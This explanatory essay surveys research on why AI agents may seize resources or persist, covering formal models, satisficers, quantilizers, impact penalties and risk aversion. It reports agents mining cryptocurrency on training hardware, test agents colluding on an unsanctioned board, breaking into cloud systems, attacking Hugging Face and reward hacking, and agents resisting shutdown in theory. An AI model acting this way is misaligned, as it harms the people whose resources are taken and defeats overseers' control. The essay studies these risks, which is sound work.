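Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of symbols. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and each region's weight sets how much a 1 there counts.

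Suppose people live in a region that reads 0101 and want it to stay that way. The agent has another region that reads 0000, and it scores 1 point for each 1 there. Without the people's resources, the agent can burn two of its own 0s for the energy to change the other two to 1s, which scores 2. If it instead burns all four symbols in the people's region, it can change all four of its own 0s and score 4.

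| Value of each 1 in the people's region | People's region at the end | Other region at the end | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.25 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.75 | X1X1 | 111X | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 |

At a value of 0.25, the people's region can make a difference of at most 1 point, so Δ is 1. Since 4 is greater than 2 + 1, the theorem applies, and the agent burns the region even though it places some value on the region. The condition fails once the value reaches 0.5. Above that, the agent keeps the 1s but still burns the 0s because they are worth nothing to it.

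At a weight of 2, the agent burns nothing in the people's region and even uses energy from elsewhere to improve it. But it improves the region by its own standard, so the people still lose their 0s. None of the four weights leaves 0101 intact. Giving a region more weight protects it only if the agent values the same features as the people who live there.

The result also depends on how much the agent could gain. If it had a better way of turning energy into 1s, it would burn the region even at values above 0.5. So if a designer sets a fixed penalty for taking resources, an agent that becomes more capable may gain enough from taking them to outweigh the penalty.

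### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that the agent takes some of a region's resources, but not that it takes all of them. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips a region almost completely because the rules make every burned symbol equally useful, as long as enough 0s remain to change elsewhere. In a world with diminishing returns, an agent might borrow a hospital's idle processors at night and have no use for the rest of the building.

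In the model, extra resources also never harm the agent, since it can leave them unused. In practice, holding resources can harm the agent, because stolen processors attract investigators and a large bank balance attracts thieves. A modeller could include these effects as changes in what the agent can do later, but the available actions would then be less likely to return at least as much as they use.

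Adding up the values of separate regions is also a strong assumption, because it lets a gain in one region offset an equal loss in another. An agent that could count theorems only if it kept the hospital running would not give up the hospital for more theorems.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several further limits. Their agent must be more or less omniscient because it always finds the best plan, and the model can't be used to determine when a limited agent would begin to take resources. The agent also stands outside its universe, which makes it awkward to represent the agent's own hardware or death. The model can include other agents only if the main agent can predict how its actions will affect them.

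Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the mathematics in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" isn't difficult and that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already accepts Omohundro's argument. That is fair, since the conclusion comes close to restating the premises. The model is still useful because it shows which assumptions a critic has to reject. Anyone who claims that powerful machines would ignore humans has to show that the resources aren't worth collecting, that the agent values the humans' region in a way that would lead it to leave them alone, or that the agent isn't the kind of maximiser the model describes.

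### Counting goals instead of assuming one

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what proportion of possible goals would lead an agent to keep more options open. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice of three. If each of the four states gets a random reward from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the right path is optimal for three quarters of the possible goals.

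Their theorems extend this reasoning to larger environments with suitable symmetries. Roughly, if one action can lead to a copy of every outcome another action can lead to, plus others, then the first action is better for most goals. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with very few possible outcomes, so it is worse for most goals. The argument applies to any reward over the final states, so the goal doesn't have to be endless.

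But it establishes less about taking resources. Choosing the right path at the fork gives the agent more options without depriving anyone else of theirs. David Thorstad argues more broadly in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that results like these fall well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. How common a goal is among all possible goals is also a poor guide to whether training will produce it, because developers don't pick goals at random. If they train an agent to stop when asked, the resulting goals may come mostly from the minority that favours stopping.

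In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow used decision theory and randomly chosen desires to test Bostrom's list of convergent goals. He found that a rational agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later, but he found no general bias towards acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies support Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe only weakly at best.

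A defender of Bostrom can answer that resources, such as money, often give an agent more choices later. This holds when the resources are easy to acquire, but acquiring them usually takes time and rules out other plans, so the bias can be towards or against acquiring them. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli addressed a different weakness by extending the theorems to decision-makers that are not optimal, provided that changing a parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. That makes the results more relevant to trained systems, but we still can't infer from them which goals training will produce.

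### Agents that took computation

ROME is a language model from Alibaba built to work as an agent. Its developers reported that during training it used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though none of the prompts had asked for mining. This was resource capture, because the processors were there to train the model.

ROME's cryptocurrency mining resembles the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot, which seeks money for tutors and books. However, the argument applies only if the agent takes resources because they help with its goal, and it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would have helped ROME with its training tasks. An agent that mined coins and spent them on extra computation for its assigned work would be much better evidence.

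The mining could also have simpler explanations. Reinforcement learning encourages a model to try many actions, and a model trained on a wide range of text about servers will have seen examples of people using them for mining. It could have produced a familiar sequence of commands without any plan for the proceeds. If the mining occurred in runs that received a high reward, training could have reinforced it by accident. To distinguish these explanations from a deliberate search for resources, it would help to know whether mining became more common as training continued and whether the model ever connected it to a task.

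A larger incident in July 2026 illustrates the mechanism more closely. OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible to solve legitimately. An investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been sharing messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the agents broke into outside cloud systems to carry it out.

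METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Reward hacking would account for that aim, but not for everything they took. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, said in an interview that the agents put considerable effort into getting better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that it was a generic capability that might help the group. This closely fits the useful-resources and foresight premises, because the agents sought the infrastructure for its general usefulness before they had a specific use for it.

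The incident fits the endless-goal premise less well. Passing a test is a limited goal, and the agents kept going at least partly because the tasks gave them no legitimate way to finish. The incident may therefore be better evidence about impossible tasks than about unbounded goals. The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what caused the behaviour, since a model can write a plausible justification for something it would have done anyway.

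The number of agents doesn't add much evidence either. They were reading one another's messages, so one agent's proposal could have spread to hundreds of others, and the 700 participants aren't independent cases. About 500 agents didn't join, but we would need to look more closely at their transcripts to tell whether they refused, never saw the plan or were busy with something else.

Some agents gave up their own environments to pass information to the others. This need not contradict the idea that agents preserve themselves. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an agent with an ordinary goal doesn't need to survive as long as some effective agent with the same goal does. If the agents were pursuing a shared goal, losing one would matter little. However, an agent that was simply following instructions on the message board would have behaved the same way.

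## Why a limited goal can still consume without limit

An agent with a modest goal may keep taking resources after its task needs no more, because it can rarely be certain that it has finished. If it always does whatever makes success most probable, it can nearly always find something more to do.

Soares illustrates this in his talk *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* with the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia* to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, so it gets no credit for extra water. But it chooses actions by their expected score, which is the probability that the cauldron is full. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's version of the talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares says that even if the broom were already 99.9% sure of success, it would use any spare resources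 to raise that probability, for example by fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It has no reason to make more, but it may keep recounting them because it can't rule out that it hallucinated or misremembers them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, classifies such cases as "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal. Recounting can lead to this because counts made with the same camera share the camera's faults. After a while, the agent gains more from building a second camera than from counting again, and then perhaps from building a laboratory to test both.

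The argument applies to agents that maximise a probability, and it is unclear how closely current language models fit that description. Some models in *SimulCost* kept searching after finding a good enough solution, but they may have been imitating thorough work instead of calculating what another attempt would add.

### The price of one more check

Suppose that success is worth 1 and the chance of failure starts at 0.001. Each check halves that chance, because it has an even chance of finding any fault, and the agent repairs what it finds. Check number *n* then adds

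*gain* = 0.001 / 2ⁿ

The table gives the results in millionths, so a cost of 0.00001 per check appears as 10.

| Check | Chance of failure afterwards | Gain from the check | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 490 |
| 2 | 250 | 250 | 240 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| 6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 7.8 | 7.8 | −2.2 |

If checks are free, every one is worth making and the agent never stops. At 0.00001 a check, it stops after six.

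Now suppose the agent can run its checks on a hospital's computers, and its goal doesn't include the hospital's losses. Each check causes the hospital a loss of 0.00001, but the agent counts this as zero, so it never stops. All the checks after the sixth, however many there are, add less than 0.000016 to the chance of success. A thousand of them cause the hospital a loss of 0.01, about 640 times the most they could add.

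### Costs, limits and deadlines in the goal

A designer can subtract a penalty from the agent's score for everything it uses. This gives the agent a reason to stop, but only if the designer includes the hospital's computers and sets the right penalty for using them. A single fixed penalty may not be enough, because borrowing an idle processor at night does little harm, while borrowing the last working one could endanger a patient.

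A fixed allowance limits an agent's use of resources without requiring a penalty for each unit used. Readers commenting on *Superintelligence 12* proposed limits on the energy an agent may use, the computing cycles it may spend on planning, or the area it may touch. An agent with an allowance of twenty checks can make no more than twenty, but its goal gives it no reason to stop at six. It might also get around the limit by starting another program to do the work. The energy limit would therefore cover all activity under the agent's control, but the proposal includes no method for measuring that activity.

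Another reader suggested accepting a range of confidence, such as 89 to 95%. The agent would stop recounting if it could stop once it reached that range. But if the designer rewarded it for staying within the range, an agent that was 99.9% sure would have a reason to make itself less sure.

Deadlines work best when they set the time at which the goal is scored. If the broom's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full at noon, nothing it does after noon can change the score, but it may still use everything within reach before then.

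Adding "as soon as possible" to a goal is less effective at limiting consumption. Gallow argues that an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because this would delay the milk. That is right before the delivery, but afterwards the agent could still keep checking that it had delivered the milk, since if it hadn't, a late delivery would be better than none.

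An agent whose goal repeats has a reason to limit what it consumes. If it must make a million paperclips every year, seizing the world's computers to recount this year's paperclips could provoke people into shutting it down, and it would then miss next year's target. This restrains the agent only while people can stop it.

Developers can also try to shorten an agent's planning horizon through training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes myopic training, which makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a limited period and so doesn't reinforce elaborate plans whose benefits come later. The paper cites evidence that this method, combined with feedback on whether an overseer approves of each step, can prevent multi-step reward hacking. But an agent with a short horizon could still waste a lot of resources within that period.

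### Penalties for side effects

These limits require the designer to anticipate what the agent might use up. An impact penalty charges the agent for changing the world, whatever the change:

*score* = *task score* − λ × *difference from the world in which the agent does nothing*

The weight λ sets how much task performance the agent should give up to avoid a change. If the penalty increases when the hospital's computers slow down, the agent has a reason to avoid slowing them, even though the designer never thought of the hospital.

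The effect of the penalty depends on how the designer measures the difference. Counting moved atoms, for example, would penalize stirring a pond more than deleting a patient's records. Turner's attainable utility preservation instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Taking over a thousand machines would greatly increase that ability, so it would bring a large penalty. The method may overlook harm to people that leaves the agent's abilities unchanged.

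Penalizing an agent for differences from a world in which it does nothing can also discourage good effects. Suppose the agent clears a server's full disk and thousands of customers can log in again. Those logins wouldn't have happened without the repair, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to block them. The designer could exempt the intended effects, but would then have to list them, and the penalty was supposed to avoid the need for long lists.

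One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought that an ordinary instruction would be enough, such as to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. He argued that an AI that can't understand the second half probably can't understand "make ten paperclips" either. Language models strengthen his point, because they interpret such instructions easily. But according to the guide's summary of Bostrom, an AI may know what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. An impact penalty therefore has to affect the agent's goals as well as its understanding.

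### Accepting what is good enough

So far, the agent still looks for the highest score. A satisficer instead takes the first option that exceeds a threshold, an idea from Herbert Simon's 1950s work on human decisions. If the broom only needs to be 99% sure that the cauldron is full, it has no reason to fetch another pail once it is 99.9% sure.

A threshold on expected output can still let an agent gamble on making an enormous amount. An agent that accepts any plan with an expected output of at least nine paperclips could accept a one-in-a-billion chance of making ten billion, because that averages ten. A threshold on the probability of success rules out this gamble.

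However, a 99% threshold doesn't rule out extreme plans that are likely to succeed. Taking over the hospital's computers and recounting a million times would put the agent above the threshold, and a satisficer will do it if that is the first adequate plan it finds. Its safety therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans, which the threshold doesn't control.

A satisficer might also build a maximiser, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out, because maximising is an effective way to exceed a threshold. Sometimes it could even be necessary. Suppose an agent needs a plan with an expected score of 18. It has an even chance of getting 16, and otherwise it can take 18 at once or wait for 20. If it knows that it will accept the 18, its expected score is only 17. Turning itself into a maximiser ensures that it will wait for the 20, which raises the expected score to 18. An agent that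 could commit itself to waiting would not need to do this.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend this objection to laziness in general in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person who hates work seems safe until he can create a tireless servant to do all his work. When people say they have no great ambitions, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a reliable genie could talk them into wiping out malaria, to show that being lazy is different from being easy to satisfy. They add that the same small effort achieves more as an agent becomes more capable.

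They accept that training could produce a model that acts lazy and turns down some temptations, but they predict that this "surface patch" would fail as developers pushed the model towards feats such as curing cancer. This is mainly because steering the world in some direction seems a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than steering it only a little and never building anything that steers harder. They also expect companies to avoid lazy models because persistent ones earn more.

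The commercial point is plausible, although a company that pays for its agents' computation also has a reason to want them to stop. The claim about stability is harder to assess because Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a lesson from past research, without an experiment that compares the two ways of planning.

The danger also depends partly on how much an agent could gain by taking more resources. A broom that is 99.9% sure of success can raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If seizing more resources has more than a 0.1% chance of ruining the task, the broom should leave them alone, even if it is a maximiser. An agent with an unbounded goal might accept a 99% chance of failure for a large enough gain. This is a good reason to prefer limited goals, but the protection shrinks as the agent gets better at taking resources safely. It also doesn't apply to an agent whose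 task people are trying to prevent, since its chance of success may start low.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a safer version of the satisficer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people would take in the same situation, weighted by how often they would take them. It then ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one at random, with more common actions more likely to be picked. At *q* = 1 the agent imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that people might take.

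The safety guarantee follows from the sampling. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains, a quantilizer can't choose any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does:

*probability of an action* ≤ *its ordinary probability* / *q*

Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding the results shows that the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the ordinary level, or 100 times when *q* = 0.01.

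Suppose one person in 100,000 would flood the building when asked to fill a cauldron, doing 1,000 units of harm, and everyone else would do none. The expected harm from asking a random person is 0.01. If flooding the building ranks in the top 1% of ways to make sure the cauldron is full, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 floods it with probability 0.001, so its expected harm is 1. A maximiser that ranks flooding first does it every time, so its expected harm is 1,000.

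The same reasoning applies to recounting. If one person in 10,000 would never stop checking, the quantilizer has at most a 1% chance of behaving that way. The reasoning also answers the objection about building a maximiser, as long as people rarely build one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer's random choice to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the problem of where a trusted distribution would come from. If one person in 100 would flood the building, those people could make up the entire top 1%, and the quantilizer would flood it every time.

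Repetition weakens the guarantee too. A 0.1% risk of flooding the building with each cauldron becomes a 63% chance of at least one flood over a thousand cauldrons. The risk can grow faster when the harm takes several steps. If the agent quantilizes each step separately at *q* = 0.01, a particular series of three actions can become up to a million times as likely as it was among people. Treating the whole series as one choice limits the increase to a factor of 100, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over complete plans.

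Carey also examined what happens when the score leaves out something the designer cares about. He proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the omitted factors can make an action worse than its score suggests by any amount, but better by only a limited amount. If there is a limit to how much worse they can make it, either imitating people or maximising gives a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitating people gives a guarantee.

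He then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In a pinball game, for instance, an agent could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Quantilizers beat maximisers in all three tasks when judged by what the designer wanted. However, plain imitation slightly beat quantilizers in two tasks, and in the third, only the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore too strong. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee, and the best result came from a different task.

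*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says satisficers and quantilizers probably won't be worth using, because they restrict an agent's planning on every task, including harmless ones. That is a serious drawback if developers want solutions that people would almost never think of. It matters less for routine work, where the best 1% of what people do is usually good enough.

Quantilizers may also favour having more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses them among other decision rules. At the fork described earlier, where one path leads to one outcome and the other to three, a quantilizer whose base distribution gives all four outcomes equal probability will take the path with three outcomes for most possible goals. Its protection comes from a base distribution in which seizing resources is rare, and choosing at random adds little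 without such a distribution.

### Risk aversion in resources

Elliott Thornley and Will MacAskill propose a remedy that lets the agent keep maximising. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they argue that developers should train AI systems to value each additional unit of money or computation less than the last. Such an agent would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have goals its developers never intended, they could pay it to cooperate rather than seize resources.

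In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill described the alternative, an agent that values money linearly. Such an agent is indifferent between a certain $1 million and an even chance of $2 million. If it had an even chance of taking over a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars, developers would have to offer it $500 trillion to match that.

Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion, in which the value of wealth *w* is

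*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*)

This never exceeds 1, however rich the agent becomes. They use α = 0.01 per dollar as an example. An even chance of taking over the world is then worth at most 0.5. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. It prefers the promise if

0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

which requires about $394. If it trusted the promise 90%, about $81 would be enough. The agent's existing wealth makes no difference to these choices.

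A more risk-averse agent isn't always safer. An agent with a risk aversion of α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10. At α = 1, it would rather steal the $10, because it places almost no value on anything beyond the first few dollars.

The proposal also fails if the agent thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promises. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this could be true of extremely powerful systems, and hope that deals with earlier systems would help people align the more powerful ones. They also think that an agent with these preferences would want to keep those preferences. If so, their proposal avoids part of the objection to laziness, because the agent can pursue its goal as hard as it likes.

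Risk aversion doesn't solve the recounting problem, because it only discourages gambles, and counting again puts nothing the agent values at risk. If the agent is rewarded only when the paperclips are really there, one more count still makes its reward slightly more certain. Risk aversion can stop the agent from seizing a hospital's computers when it might get caught, but not when it runs no risk.

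There is some evidence that developers can train this preference. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, trained each of four open-weight models to behave as a copy of itself did when prompted with a short description of a risk-averse character. The training used open-ended situations, such as handling an incident or sharing out computing power, but not the multiple-choice gambles used in the main test.

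The two Gemma models came close to matching their prompted copies on the main test, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the test format changed, such as by having the model act through a tool, the best Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained directly on worked answers to the gambles. The Qwen results are the best of twelve versions of the description, so a typical version would probably do worse. On Gemma, the models trained on worked answers did at least as well.

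The training also had side effects. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

These results show that training can change what a model chooses when someone describes a gamble to it. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, since their prediction is about developers pushing a more capable model to do something very difficult. Dhoot and colleagues mostly used hypothetical prizes, and didn't test whether a risk-averse model would stop checking its work when it could check again without losing anything.

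## Persisting after a task has stopped making sense

The agents described so far keep working because a little more effort might still help. An agent can also keep working when more effort can't help because someone has cancelled the task, the facts have changed or the task was impossible from the start. Checking at every step whether to continue takes time too, and an agent that always does so may never finish anything.

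### Why an agent needs commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people need intentions because they have limited time and attention. A mind without these limits could work out the best action at every moment and would not need a settled plan. Rao and Georgeff (2013) applied his argument to software in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first published in 1991. They use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which an agent has beliefs, goals and intentions, which are plans it has committed to carrying out.

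Intentions save an agent work in two ways. They give it definite problems to solve, so an agent that intends to prove a theorem by induction can start on the first case. They also rule out conflicting options. If the agent has set aside a server's spare processors for a backup, it doesn't have to keep considering whether to use them for the proof. Rao and Georgeff contrast this with classical decision theory, which assumes that an agent can weigh every alternative before it acts. A real agent may not be able to list every alternative, and the world keeps changing while it deliberates.

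Without commitment, an agent can work all day and achieve nothing. Suppose it has two approaches to a proof, and every hour of work on one reveals a difficulty that makes the other look slightly better. If it always switches to the better-looking approach, it may finish neither.

Commitment has the opposite risk, that the agent continues with its plan after the reason for it has gone. Wray and Laird (2011), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, give the example of a program that flies a simulated fighter plane. The program counts the aircraft, finds that the enemy has more, and chooses a defensive tactic. When an enemy plane flees, the numbers become equal and the program should switch to an offensive tactic. But it stored its earlier count as an assumption, so it continues with the defensive tactic unless a programmer has written a rule for this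 situation. Wray and Laird found the same fault in an experimental system that stacked blocks. The agent had recorded that a space was empty, and it could try to put a block there after another block had filled the space.

### Three rules for giving up a goal

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three rules for when an agent should drop an intention.

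1. Blind commitment: the agent keeps the goal until it believes it has achieved it.
2. Single-minded commitment: the agent keeps the goal until it believes it has achieved it or that achieving it is impossible.
3. Open-minded commitment: the agent keeps the goal until it believes it has achieved it or no longer wants it.

Suppose an agent is trying to prove a theorem and finds a counterexample. A blindly committed agent keeps trying to prove the theorem, while a single-minded agent stops. If the agent's owner instead loses interest in the theorem, a single-minded agent continues because a proof is still possible. An open-minded agent stops if it wants the proof only for its owner's sake. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can't have a goal that it believes to be impossible, so an open-minded agent would also stop when it found the counterexample.

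Nothing within a blindly committed agent makes it stop pursuing an impossible goal. The other rules don't guarantee that an agent will stop either, because they depend on what it believes. It may wrongly believe that it can still succeed, or give up when it could have succeeded. The rules also don't specify how often the agent should check whether to continue. An open-minded agent that never reads its messages will keep working after its owner cancels the task, just as a blindly committed one would.

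### The Tileworld experiments

*Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes a simulation that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built to study this problem. A simulated robot moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes while the world changes unpredictably. The experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best division of the robot's time between thinking and acting to depend largely on its environment.

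Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this with a simpler version that had no tiles, so the robot scored just by reaching a hole. Holes appeared at random places, were worth different amounts, and vanished after a while. Kinny and Georgeff measured a robot's effectiveness as its score divided by the total value of all the holes that had appeared. They also varied the rate of change, meaning how fast the world ran compared with the robot. Holes continued to appear and vanish while the robot planned.

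The robots differed in how much of a plan they carried out before reconsidering it. Bold robots finished the whole plan first, while cautious robots reconsidered after every step. When the world changed slowly, the bold robots did better because the cautious ones spent much of their time confirming plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, the cautious robots did better because the bold ones kept heading for holes that had vanished and missed new ones nearby.

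How much an agent should persist therefore depends on its environment. Kinny and Georgeff also tried robots that stuck to a plan unless a specific event occurred, such as the target hole vanishing. These robots get most of the benefit of commitment without chasing holes that no longer exist, if they can notice the event without much effort.

### Choosing how often to reconsider

A designer may not know how fast an agent's world will change. Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge proposed in 2001 that the agent should choose how often to reconsider its intentions while it runs. Their agent compares what it expects to gain by deliberating with what it expects to gain by taking the next step of its plan. This applies the value of computation to deciding whether to keep an intention. In their Tileworld tests, this agent outperformed agents with a fixed policy for reconsideration.

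The agent that divides its time between a proof and a server's alarms faces the same choice. Suppose it works on the proof for *T* minutes, then takes *c* minutes to read the alarms and decide whether to continue. Important alarms arrive at random, one every *m* minutes on average. If an alarm makes all further work on the proof pointless until the next review, the share of the agent's time that is useful is

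*useful share* = *m*(1 − *e*^(−*T*/*m*)) / (*T* + *c*)

The table assumes that each review takes one minute.

| Time between reviews | Useful share with an important alarm every 8 hours | Useful share with an important alarm every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 49% |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 88% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 78% | 8% |

As in Tileworld, an agent that reviews its work every two hours does better than one that reviews it every minute when alarms are rare, but much worse when they are common. An interval between the two is best in both cases. The agent that had moved 99% of its computation to the proof checked for alarms only once every four hours. At that interval, it wastes about a fifth of its time on a quiet server and nearly all of it on a busy one.

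When choosing how often to review its task, an agent has to consider how often alarms occur, how quickly harm follows them, and how serious that harm is. A Tileworld robot that misses a hole loses a few points, but a server with a full disk may lose its customers' data. If the disk fills 15 minutes after the alarm, a review every 30 minutes will often be too late, even though that schedule wastes the least time when alarms are rare.

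An agent that decides how often to review the server could also be misled by looking too rarely. If some alarms come and go between reviews without leaving a record, the agent will see few of them. It may then conclude that the server is quiet and look even less often.

### Repeated actions in LLM agents

LLM agents often repeat something they have already done, even though the model reads the latest observation and chooses again at every step. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call with the same arguments and the same result. In one of the paper's runs, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and found the same one each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

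Chen and colleagues measured loops on CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, looped at least once in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. Harnesses often replace older steps with a summary to keep a long run within the model's input limit. The share of runs with a loop rose to 57.3% when the harness did this after the history passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the threshold was 2,048 tokens.

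Forgetting explains part of this. In a test on 300 histories, the agent repeated its last completed call 48.8% of the time when the record of that call was deleted, compared with 3.3% when the same histories were left intact. But in about a quarter of runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call even though its history still contained the record word for word.

An agent may also persist because the model continues the repetitive pattern in its own history, much as GPT-4o mini seemed to continue a number sequence in the *BioBlue* runs. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent looped less when the researchers added random errors to its observations, and settings with fewer loops had higher success rates (a correlation of −0.69). Random errors contain no useful information about the task, so they may help by interrupting the repetition. This explanation remains a guess because the evidence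 is a correlation.

Runs with loops also fail more often. Chen and colleagues found that, on average across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. The gap was larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose failure rates were 48% and 12%. Difficult tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so these figures don't show how much harm the loops do.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually ended a loop over the action it had been repeating. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the agent took about a third as many steps, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Loops seem to have wasted steps without causing most of this model's failures. The same method helped larger models more, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%. For those models, loops probably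 used up steps that could have solved the task.

Other studies count repetition differently, so their rates aren't comparable. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that 21% of a web agent's actions were repeats. An agent that wrote its whole plan in advance had a rate of 19%, and its failures came more from adding irrelevant steps. Both harnesses stopped a run if the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same page, so the agents might have repeated themselves more without that limit.

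Some repetition is useful. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) ignores the first two times an agent takes an action in a given state, and still finds repetition in successful runs. *TIDE* (2026) counts a loop only if the agent returns to an earlier state without progress and then immediately repeats the same cycle, so an agent that backs out of a dead end and tries a new path doesn't count as looping. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, by contrast, an agent that reads a server's alarms twice and finds none has looped, even though it learns from the second reading that nothing has happened since the first. Their definition works best for tasks in which nothing changes unless the agent acts.

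Most of these loops are too short to count as absorption. Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 repeated actions on average, and developers normally cap the length of a run. Hou and colleagues note that LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has such a cap and comes with a warning that disabling it may cause infinite loops.

### A shopkeeper with a false belief

A misunderstanding can have more serious effects in a longer run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order products by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run typically used about 25 million tokens. The model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it could save notes.

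Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for one person who played for five hours. In its worst run it finished with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped making sales before its runs ended, Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 82% of the run and Gemini 2.0 Pro after 16%. The models often seemed to give up rather than persist. For example, o3-mini went through long periods when it did little but wait for the next day.

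Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run went wrong when the model believed an order had arrived before it had. It told its assistant, a second program that handled the physical work, to stock the machine, which failed because there was nothing to stock. The model also believed it would fail after ten days without a sale, when the real condition was ten days without paying the daily fee. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails about a "critical system failure", and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the fee, the model tried to contact the FBI.

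The model noticed the failed restocking and the continuing fee, and both changed what it did next, but neither led it to correct the belief behind its behaviour. It could have explained the failed restocking by checking whether the order had arrived, and it could have concluded from the fee that the business was still open. Under the rule of single-minded commitment, the model was right to drop the goal of running the shop once it believed that the shop couldn't be saved, but following the rule produced a bad result because that belief was false.

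The test made this worse because the harness prompted the model to keep going whenever it replied without using a tool. A model that had decided to close its business therefore had no simple way to stop.

According to The Decoder, the breakdowns typically began when an agent misread its status, then got stuck in a loop or abandoned the task. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between these failures and when the model's memory filled up. This is consistent with the finding that summaries cause loops, because an agent can keep a false belief even if it remembers everything. The models tested are well behind current ones, and five runs of each are too few to show how often such breakdowns happen.

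### The Hugging Face incident

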